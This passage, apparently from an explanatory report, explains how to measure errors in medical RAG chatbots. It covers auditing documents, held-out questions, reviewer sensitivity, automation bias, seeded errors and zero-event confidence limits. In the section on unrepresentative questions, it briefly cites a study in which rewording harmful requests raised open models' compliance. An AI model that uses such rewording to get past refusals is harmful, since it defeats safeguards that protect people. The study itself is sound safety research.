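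Documents did not help GPT-5.4, a newer model than the two whose answers the experts judged. On the clinical cases, it was 5.0 points less accurate with ordinary RAG than without documents. After the repairs it was still 1.0 point less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. A strong model may already know enough to answer public exam questions and published cases, but it can get a hospital's opening hours or a national drug list only from the documents.

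### Why correct answers can hide a faulty knowledge base

A strong model also makes it harder to find gaps in the documents by checking its answers, because it can often answer without them. In Kim and colleagues' study, some essential facts appeared in none of the 16 passages. GPT-4o's answers still scored 56.4% for completeness on those facts, compared with 66.8% on facts whose passages it had retrieved and cited. The two groups contain different facts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that missing passages are hard to detect from the answers alone. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that three models correctly answered at least 35% of the questions in one general-knowledge test even though the retrieved text was insufficient.

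A wrong document can go unnoticed in the same way. If a leaflet gives an outdated dose and the model replaces it with the correct one from its training, the doctor approves the answer and the leaflet stays in the knowledge base. The outdated dose may reach a patient months later, when the builders switch to a model that follows its sources more closely. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* therefore counts a correct answer that disregards the evidence as a type of error.

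Baur and colleagues told their model to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise to reply that it had no information. This instruction reduces answers drawn from outside the passages, but a team should check that the model follows it. A simple test is to remove a document temporarily and repeat the questions that depend on it. If the chatbot still answers them, those questions are a poor test of the document.

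Most passages also never come up in a pilot. The orthopaedic chatbot had 18,197 passages and retrieved at most five per question, so the 100 generated questions in its automated test could reach no more than 500 passages, or 2.7%. The actual number was probably lower, because different questions often retrieve the same popular pages. With Ren's 63,650 passages and three per question, 200 test questions would reach less than 1%. Errors in passages that are never retrieved don't affect the score.

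### Auditing the documents directly

Somebody therefore has to check the source documents. The first step is a register that lists each document's publisher, edition, date, country, intended reader and the person responsible for replacing it. Ren's software stores the source and page number with each passage, so a reviewer can trace a doubtful answer to the original page.

A document's date is quick to check but easy to misinterpret. A leaflet from 2025 may repeat advice from 2015, and an old guideline may still be in force. The auditor should find out whether the publisher has replaced or withdrawn the document.

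For doses, a program can list every sentence that contains a number and a unit, and a pharmacist can compare the list with a current reference. The pharmacist should read the stored passages rather than the original PDF. If the software has shifted a table column or lost a decimal point, the error will appear only in the stored copy, which is the one the chatbot uses.

Contradictions are harder to find because the two statements may be hundreds of pages apart. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, automated the search on research abstracts about medicines. Their program pairs similar sentences from different documents, and a second model estimates how likely they are to contradict each other. A clinician still has to read the flagged pairs, since two doses may differ simply because one is for newborns. The method can also miss a conflict that is clear only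 when several sentences are read together.

Javadi and colleagues also tried to measure the harm that contradictions do. They gave five models either the abstracts most similar to the question or the most contradictory ones, and report that word overlap with the correct answers was an average of 18.2% lower with the contradictory abstracts. The scores they list for the five models show a fall of only about 13%. The least contradictory abstracts produced about three quarters of that fall, so most of it probably came from using less relevant text. The study therefore gives better evidence that a program can look for contradictions than that contradictions caused the lower scores.

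Real chatbots encounter conflicting sources, as ASHABot did with government documents. In Ren's tests, 16 answers that a grader had counted as unfaithful to their sources turned out to reflect contradictions within the guidelines. Only nine of the 157 studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues evaluated how a system handles conflicting evidence. When the auditor finds a conflict, a named clinician should decide which statement applies and record the reason. Asking several doctors to correct answers separately can create new conflicts, as happened with CataractBot.

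Checking whether advice applies locally requires someone who works where the users live. The collection for Zanzibar combines national documents with guidelines from the World Health Organization, Britain and the United States. A British page can be correct and current and still recommend a test that the local clinic cannot perform. The auditor should check drug names, available equipment, referral routes and telephone numbers. The auditor should also remove text that was never meant as advice, like the student exercise that the search returned for the woman with severe vomiting.

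Most teams can't read tens of thousands of passages, but they can read all those about emergencies and doses, then the ones the search retrieves most often, and then a random sample of the rest. The sample shows roughly how many errors remain in the unread passages.

### Freezing versions and rerunning old questions

To find out whether the repairs improved the chatbot, the team needs a frozen version of everything that affects its answers, including the documents, dictionary, search settings, instructions and model. Ren's software gives each document a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so any change to the text changes the code. Without a record of every version, a team can't tell whether a better score came from its new instructions or from the supplier updating the model.

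The team should then rerun all the old questions, including those the chatbot answered correctly, because repairing one answer can spoil another. It should also rerun the unchanged version, since answers vary by chance. In the repair experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a rerun without any changes altered about a quarter of the individual responses. The number of replies in which Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information fell from 145 to 128 without any repair, then to 101 with the new instructions. Measured against the original 145, the repair would have appeared to reduce such replies by 44 instead of 27.

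Chance is especially likely to make a repair look effective when a team retests only the questions the chatbot got wrong. In a hypothetical pilot, 40 answers are wrong, 20 of them to questions that the chatbot gets wrong half the time. If the team changes nothing and asks those 20 again, about ten answers will be correct and will look like successful repairs. The team will not notice that some similar questions, answered correctly in the first round, would now get wrong answers.

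Some questions should stay out of the repair work altogether. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team uses 200 questions to find and correct faults and keeps another 100 locked away:

| Questions | Correct before repairs | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 used for repairs | 160 (80%) | 190 (95%) |
| 100 kept unseen | 80 (80%) | 85 (85%) |

The team has repaired 36 of the 40 known failures but broken six answers that used to be correct, leaving 190 of 200 correct, or 95%. That score mostly reflects the team's ability to fix faults it had already seen, sometimes by adding the exact answer a question called for. The better estimate for new questions is 85%, though with only 100 questions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

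The gap between the two scores is not always so large. Jiang and colleagues adjusted their diagnostic program using 98 cases labelled by experts and kept another 52 for evaluation. The program's agreement with the experts rose from 73 to 83 of the 98 cases and from 35 to 40 of the 52, about ten percentage points in each group. They had accepted only three of the twelve changes they tried, and they had kept all the messages from one conversation in the same group. A pilot team should likewise keep rewordings of a question together. If "head pain, eyes blurry" is among the repair questions and a fuller version is among the unseen ones, the fuller version does not test the chatbot on a new question.

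If an unseen question exposes a dangerous answer, the team has to repair the fault, and after that the question no longer counts as unseen. The team needs a new question to replace it, preferably from a user rather than someone who knows what has just been fixed.

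## How often clinicians notice a wrong answer

Every score so far counts an answer as correct if the reviewers accepted it. But reviewers overlook some mistakes, just as a medical test misses some cases of a disease. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer marks as wrong.

Suppose 20 of 200 answers are wrong and the reviewer's sensitivity is 60%. She finds 12, so the builders see an error rate of 6% instead of 10%. If they knew her sensitivity, they could divide 12 by 0.6 to get the true count of 20. The best evidence for estimating sensitivity comes from experiments in which researchers knew where the mistakes were.

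### Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues ran one of these experiments in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and could edit each draft before "sending" it, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

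Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error. Five noticed the problem with the sick child. The average physician missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent a given flawed draft unedited, so others must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Edits to the wording are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the medical content. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

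The 33% figure is probably too pessimistic for a pilot. Pilot reviewers aren't trying to clear an inbox, and a good rating form includes a direct question about missing warnings. The experiment also counted errors that physicians failed to correct, and a physician may have noticed the typo but thought it harmless. The figure may be more accurate for a doctor who checks a chatbot's live answers between appointments. However, a pilot reviewer who has to read 200 answers will get more tired than a physician who read 18 in the experiment.

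### Doctors told to look for errors

Doctors do better when finding errors is their only task. For *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of clinical notes, annotators inserted a single medical error into about half of the notes. Two doctors then read 569 notes and had to say whether each contained an error and, if so, in which sentence.

| Type of error | Doctor 1: rejected the note | Doctor 1: found the sentence | Doctor 2: rejected the note | Doctor 2: found the sentence |
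|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Next step in care | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Choice of medicine | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Cause of infection | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

Weighting these figures by how common each type was in the full test set gives an overall sensitivity of about 81% for Doctor 1 and 71% for Doctor 2. The figures for causes of infection are based on very few notes.

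The doctors often rejected a note for the wrong reason. Doctor 1 rejected 83% of the notes in which the next step in care was wrong but picked out the faulty sentence in only 60%. In a pilot, such a rejection would count as a success for the reviewer, but the builders would then change a correct sentence and leave the mistake in place, so reviewers should mark the words they object to.

The doctors also rejected correct notes, roughly 22% of them for Doctor 1 and 28% for Doctor 2. These figures follow from their sensitivities and the share of all notes they judged correctly, which was 79.6% for Doctor 1 and 71.6% for Doctor 2. If a reviewer with rates like Doctor 1's checked 200 answers, ten of them wrong, they would reject eight of the wrong answers and 42 of the right ones. The reviewer would therefore reject 25% of the answers, although the chatbot's true error rate was 5%. Someone has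 to check the rejected answers before the team counts them as errors, and that check would not find the two wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

### Answers that differ by one word

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, used much smaller mistakes. They had a language model change a single fact in each answer to a medical research question, usually by altering a word or a number. In one pair, mortality rises in patients "with" head injuries in the true answer and "without" them in the false one.

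Three people with biomedical training each judged 120 such pairs, with no time limit. They saw the question, a retrieved snippet of evidence and both answers, with the differing words highlighted. Their majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 53.3. F1 combines precision and recall in one score, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for false and true answers. With equal numbers of each, flipping a coin gives about 50 and accepting every answer gives 33.3, so the annotators did only slightly better than guessing.

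Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 for the annotators. This is far higher than one would expect from people who were nearly guessing, although Kwok and colleagues call it near chance. If each annotator had been right 55% of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, any two would have agreed on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the pairs, for a kappa of about 0.01. This calculation assumes a choice between two answers, although the annotators could also say they were unsure. Even so, a kappa of 0.42 suggests that they often accepted the same false answer. That would also explain why the majority verdict was no better than the individual ones, which scored 54.2 to 57.5.

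One likely reason is that all three saw the same snippet, which did not always contain the fact needed to decide. The researchers resolved disputed pairs by checking the full document. Some pairs also had no clear error. On the 106 pairs with a confirmed error, the majority verdict scored 58.5.

The paper's abstract attributes the result to "expert clinicians", which is too strong. The paper mentions only biomedical training and lists licensed clinicians as an improvement for a future study. Many practising doctors would also find the questions unfamiliar, for example which of two signalling molecules suppresses a certain gene. The researchers kept only false answers that a language model ranked above the true ones, so the set was deliberately hard. The result is a warning about subtle errors in unfamiliar material, but it can't be used to estimate how often an obstetrician would catch errors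 in advice on headaches in pregnancy.

The paper's best-known figures, 91% and 35%, are scores for language models, not people. GPT-4o scored 91.3 when given the right passage and 47.2 when given a wrong one. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 71.1 to 35.0. The abstract pairs GPT-4o's higher score with Qwen3-4B's lower one. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether a wrong passage misleads human readers as badly, but a team that gives an LLM grader the chatbot's own search results should expect less accurate grading when the search has failed.

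### Omissions, doses, negations and unfamiliar subjects

In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. Measured rates only partly support the idea that this makes omissions harder to notice. In *CARE*, a preliminary study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), clinicians compared AI-written medical summaries with the source documents and found 50.4% of the important omissions. That is lower than the MEDEC doctors' rates for wrong statements, but the tasks were different. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that the physicians in the experiment with 18 patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They caught few of either, so omissions may be no harder to notice than other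 mistakes when people are reading quickly.

Clinicians also differ about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program listed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the list independently. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. In a pilot, some clinicians who appear to miss an error may instead disagree that the missing sentence was needed.

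Clinicians can spot an absurd dose more easily than one that would be right for a different patient. An adult dose, for example, looks familiar even in an answer about a newborn. O'Kane and colleagues cite a speech-recognition system that changed the minimum time for wearing an orthodontic facemask from 16 hours a day to ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice the error at once, but a general practitioner might have no reason to doubt it.

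An error in a negation gives the reader even fewer clues. If "do not take ibuprofen" loses its "not", the sentence is still fluent and on topic, and a reader who knows the correct advice may see the sentence she expects. One automated detector that Kwok and colleagues tested caught 58.8% of flipped negations and 76.5% of changed numbers. They don't break down the human annotators' results this way, so it is a guess that people have the same weakness.

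These difficulties combine when clinicians review answers outside their own field. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check. A maternal-health chatbot will get questions about skin, teeth and diabetes. An obstetrician who rates all the answers will catch a different share of the wrong ones in each subject, and an average across subjects will hide the low shares.

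### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Reviewers in a pilot are prone to it because they read the chatbot's answer before forming their own.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval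 8.3 to 19.7). Because only three of the six recommendations contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably larger.

The effect was much stronger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Choosing senior reviewers therefore helps, but even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

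Evidence from routine care is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A program could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying it. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

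Reviewers in a pilot know that their job is to criticise, which should protect them to some extent. But the radiologists' experience suggests that a reviewer who has read thirty good answers in a row will have learned to trust the chatbot, and may miss an error in the thirty-first.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

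Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the daily workload of 14 breast radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, and all six found seven of them, so radiologists were able to see these cancers. False alarms were somewhat less common in daily work (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

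Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. All of this research concerns images, and reading an answer about headaches is a different activity, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to a pilot.

If the effect does exist for text, it distorts comparisons between pilot rounds. Suppose 20 of 200 answers are wrong in the first round and reviewers catch 80% of them, or 16. Repairs halve the number of wrong answers to 10 in the second round, but reviewers catch only 60% of them, or 6, because errors are now rarer. The team will report that errors fell by more than 60%, although they fell by half. For the same reason, the MEDEC doctors' sensitivities may overstate the share of errors that reviewers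 would catch in a good chatbot's answers, since about half the notes those doctors read contained an error.

### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

The most direct remedy is to place known mistakes (seeded errors) among the answers and measure what share the reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method of inserting old mammograms as a routine quality check, and a pilot can insert wrong answers much more easily.

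For example, a team could put errors into 20 correct answers by removing the warning from eight, changing the dose in four, reversing a negation in four, and giving advice for the wrong group of patients in four. It then mixes these with 200 real answers. Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 20 seeded errors, a sensitivity of 60%, and find nine real errors. The estimated number of real errors is 9 / 0.6 = 15, so about six are still undiscovered. With only 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could be from 11 to 25. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming the reviewers found every error.

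The team should look at the detection rate for each type of seeded error separately. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested automated graders by planting faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. One grader detected 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. A clinician could likewise have a high overall detection rate but never notice missing warnings.

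Seeded errors are only useful if they resemble the chatbot's own mistakes. For part of MEDEC, the annotators had to make each error contradict at least two other places in the note, so an attentive reader could find it without outside knowledge. A chatbot's wrong dose may contradict nothing else in the answer. The best seeds are therefore real errors from earlier rounds that have since been fixed, shown to reviewers who haven't seen them.

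Too many seeds also change what they measure, because frequent errors may keep reviewers more alert than usual. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly for that reason. The radiologists had agreed to take part and learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Reviewers in a pilot should likewise know that seeds exist, but not which answers they are. Afterwards, the team has to remove every seed from its records. If it stores approved answers in the knowledge base, a seed that nobody caught could be sent to patients.

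Seeds can also serve as practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each one, helped. The bursts also raised false alarms, which is acceptable in a pilot if a second person checks the rejected answers. A session could begin with the reviewer rating and then discussing ten answers, half of them wrong.

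### Showing sources and writing an answer first

Reviewers should catch more wrong answers when they have something to compare them with. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, checking a transcript is easier than checking medical advice, because there is a definite record of what the speaker said.

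A chatbot's reviewers can check its answers against the retrieved passages, but this mainly helps them catch additions and misquotations. If the search missed the page on danger signs, the passages won't mention blurred vision, and an answer that omits it will appear to match its sources. Kwok and colleagues' annotators had the same problem with their snippets. Reviewers therefore need access to the full documents as well.

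Clinicians miss some omissions even when software points to them. Bedi and colleagues built a program that highlights sentences in the source that seem important and are probably missing from the summary. Clinicians reported 50.4% of the omissions without the highlights and 60.3% with them. Together, the omissions that clinicians reported and those that the program highlighted made up 79.0% of the total, so clinicians passed over some that were marked on their screens. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI output do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

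Reviewers who write the reference answer or the list of essential points before they see the chatbot's answer also avoid the anchor that causes automation bias. The evidence for this remedy is indirect and comes from tests of software. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of LLM grader on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one damaged. The graders gave the damaged note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions helped little, but having the program list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more. The two versions of this method still detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of intact notes.

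A list that reviewers write themselves will omit whatever they don't know. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that blurred vision is a danger sign in pregnancy will leave it off the list and then approve an answer that doesn't mention it.

### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

A second reviewer finds some of the errors that the first one missed. If each reviewer finds one third of the errors, as the physicians did with the 18 messages, and their misses are independent, two reviewers together would find 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the errors. Finding at least 90% would take six reviewers. If each reviewer finds 80% of the errors, two would find 96%.

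Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same answers. Each finds 15 true errors, and five of these are the same. A found five of B's 15 errors, so A's sensitivity appears to be 5/15, or one third. If A's 15 errors are a third of the total, the total is

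15 × 15 / 5 = 45.

Together they have found 15 + 15 − 5 = 25 different errors, which leaves 20 that nobody has seen. A team that merged the two lists and repaired those 25 errors might have believed it was finished.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared errors, which is small. With seven shared errors it would be 32, and with three it would be 75. It also assumes that every finding is a true error. If three of the ten findings that only A reported and three of the ten that only B reported were false alarms, the estimate would be 12 × 12 / 5 = 29. The team therefore has to settle the disputed answers before calculating the estimate. Disagreements like those in *OmitEHR* about which omissions matter make this difficult.

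The method also assumes that an error one reviewer overlooks is no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose the answers contain another 30 errors that neither doctor could recognise because both trained before the guideline changed. The doctors would still find 15 errors each, with five in common, so the estimate would still be 45, but the true number would be 75. The agreement among Kwok and colleagues' annotators suggests that such shared blind spots can be large. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when the reviewers have similar training.

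Reviewers with different backgrounds are likely to share fewer blind spots. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a rule-based program caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority of LLM graders caught 87%. Together they caught 97%. The same should hold for people, so a team with one obstetrician may gain more from adding a pharmacist or an experienced midwife than from adding another obstetrician. The formula's estimate then tends to be too high rather than too low, because the reviewers find different kinds of errors. If the pharmacist finds mostly wrong doses and the obstetrician mostly missing warnings, their lists will overlap very little even if together they have found most of the errors.

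## How many answers must be reviewed to find a rare error

Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors gives an estimate of how many they both missed, but only if they found some. Many pilots end with no severe errors on either list. The chatbot may make none, or the pilot may have been too small to reveal one.

### The chance of catching at least one

Let *r* be the share of answers that contain a severe error, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity, and *n* the number of answers reviewed. A given answer leads to a caught error if it contains one and the reviewer notices it, which has a probability of *rs*. If the answers are independent of each other, the chance that none of them leads to a caught error is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

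1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a severe error and a team reviews 100. Even a perfect reviewer has only a 63% chance of finding at least one, because a sample of 100 may contain none. A reviewer who detects 35% of severe errors, about what physicians achieved in the experiment with 18 patient messages, has a 30% chance and would usually report none.

If 0.1% of answers contained an error, reviewers who never missed an error would have a 31% chance of finding at least one in 374 answers, the number that field workers judged for ASHABot. Since 75 of those replies were "I don't know", only 299 could contain wrong advice, which lowers the chance to 26%.

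Veterinarians use the same formula to support claims that a region is free of a cattle disease. They first choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to detect, and then calculate the chance that their tests would find at least one case at that level (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). For example, *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies the formula to 1,248 samples from animals in Thailand. With a perfect test, that many samples would have a 71% chance of revealing a virus if 0.1% of animals carried it and a 99.8% chance if 0.5% carried it.

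A pilot team could report its results in the same way. "We had an 80% chance of catching a severe error if the rate was 1%" is more informative than "two doctors reviewed 200 answers". The formula doesn't account for false alarms, so veterinarians retest every positive animal, and a pilot team should likewise recheck every rejected answer.

### The rule of three

The formula can also be turned around to find which error rates are still plausible when reviewers have found nothing. With perfect reviewers, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

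*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper 95% confidence limit and the shortcut the rule of three.

The classic medical statement of the rule of three is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the upper limit for the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. A limit of 12 in 100 corresponds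 to a series of only about 25 operations.

The rule of three needs a correction when reviewers miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a pilot, this thoroughness can be measured as reviewer sensitivity (*s*), the proportion of severe errors that reviewers catch. If they find none in *n* answers, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 3/(*ns*). For 200 answers, that limit is 1.5% if reviewers catch every severe error, but 4.3% if their sensitivity is 0.35.

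If perfect reviewers find one severe error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*. A team that finds one error can't repair it and then report 3/*n* for the same answers.

The table shows how many answers a team must review for a 95% chance of catching at least one severe error. A sensitivity of 0.8 is close to that of the better doctor in the MEDEC study, who was looking only for errors.

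| Severe error rate | Perfect reviewers | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.35 | Severe errors expected in 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 370 | 860 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,700 | 8,600 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,000 | 86,000 | 5 |

Bologna and colleagues' physicians took four minutes to rate a whole answer. At that pace, one doctor would need more than 14 weeks of full-time work to review 8,600 answers.

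### From error rates to expected harm

If one in twenty of India's ASHAs asked a chatbot a single question, it would give 50,000 answers. Even at a severe error rate of 0.1%, about 50 of those answers would contain a severe error, though chance would usually vary the count between 36 and 64.

A pilot that finds no severe errors may not rule out many of them in a larger set of answers. If perfect reviewers find none in 374 answers, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 0.8%, or 400 in 50,000 answers. If reviewers catch only 35% of severe errors, the limit is 2.3%, or about 1,150. These limits are the highest values compatible with the pilot result at 95% confidence, not forecasts.

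Some severe errors won't cause harm, because the user will ignore the advice or ask someone else. If one in ten did cause harm, 50 severe errors would harm five people. A pilot can't measure that proportion, because its test users aren't ill.

The expected number of errors is also easy to confuse with the probability of seeing at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. Reviewing 100 answers gives the same chance of seeing at least one error if the error rate is 1%.

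### Clustered questions

The formula counts every answer as independent evidence. But the chatbot may get all ten test questions about danger signs right or all ten wrong, depending on whether the knowledge base has a page on them. The team therefore learns less from ten answers on one topic than from ten on different topics.

Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size,

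*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of answers per topic. The intracluster correlation *ρ* is 0 if answers on one topic are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives an example of a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial infection of cattle. It would need 545 animals if they were independent, but 1,477 if the vets test 20 per herd and *ρ* is 0.09.

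Suppose a pilot has 200 answers, ten on each of 20 topics. If *ρ* is 0.1, the effective sample is 200/1.9, or about 105 answers, and the upper limit on the error rate after finding no errors rises from 1.5% to 2.9%. If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample is only 36 answers and the limit is about 8%. In animal and human health surveys, *ρ* values above 0.4 are uncommon. They may be more common for chatbots, because one missing page can cause errors across a whole topic.

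The correction was designed for estimating averages and somewhat understates the chance of catching a rare error. At an error rate of 1%, perfect reviewers would have an 87% chance of catching at least one error in 200 independent answers. With the clustering above and a *ρ* of 0.1, the correction lowers this to 65%, while a common statistical model of clustered data (the beta-binomial) gives 75%. In either case, the team would learn more by covering more topics with fewer questions on each.

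### Unrepresentative questions and changing systems

The upper limit applies only to the kind of questions the team asked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, and the results can be sobering. If 300 answers contain no severe errors, the overall limit is 1%. But if only 15 of the 300 questions were about danger signs, the limit for danger signs is about 18%. (The exact formula is better here, because the rule of three is inaccurate for samples this small.)

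The wording of a question can matter as much as its topic. Angell and colleagues took 309 requests for harmful help, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each, and estimated how often smaller open models would comply. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would comply about one time in a million with the original wording and 19% of the time with the worst rewording. Health questions differ from requests that a model is trained to refuse, so the effect may not be the same size. But a safe answer to one wording is weak evidence that a chatbot will answer other wordings safely.

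Changing the chatbot during the pilot reduces the number of reviewed answers that count toward the error limit. Suppose a team reviews 100 answers in each of three rounds, makes repairs after the first two, and finds no severe errors in the third. Only the last 100 answers came from the version it will release, so the upper limit on that version's rate of severe errors is 3%, not 1%.

Even that limit is too low if the team decided to repeat rounds of review and repair until one found no severe errors. If 1% of answers contain a severe error, reviewers who catch every error still have a 37% chance of finding none in 100 answers. Even if the repairs achieve nothing, the chance that at least one of three such rounds finds no severe errors is 75%. If reviewers catch only 35% of severe errors, it is 97%. The team can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how many answers it will review from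 the final version, and by reporting every round.

*s* is an average over different kinds of errors. For a kind the reviewer never notices, *s* is zero, so reading more answers won't help and 3/(*ns*) gives no upper limit.

### Why stronger models are harder to test

A better language model makes fewer severe errors, so reviewers must read more answers to find one. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a perfect reviewer's chance of catching at least one severe error in 200 answers drops from 87% to 18%. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.35, it drops from 50% to 7%. Reviewers may also become less sensitive as errors become rarer, as radiologists do with rare cancers, so reviewing ten times as many answers may not be enough to restore the original chance.

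Users still benefit, since 50,000 answers would contain 50 severe errors instead of 500. But a small pilot can't confirm the improvement. If reviewers find no severe errors in 200 answers, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 1.5%, whether the model is from 2023 or 2026.

Comparing two versions that both rarely make errors requires reviewing even more answers. A team with perfect reviewers would need about 47,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a repair halved the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. For errors this rare, a team usually has to judge a repair by whether it removes the cause, not by whether the overall rate falls.

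### Concentrating on dangerous topics

Testing more of the dangerous questions and weighting the results, as described earlier, also raises the chance of catching a severe error. Suppose 5% of real questions involve danger signs, and the chatbot makes severe errors on 2% of these and on no others. Its overall rate of severe errors is then 0.1%.

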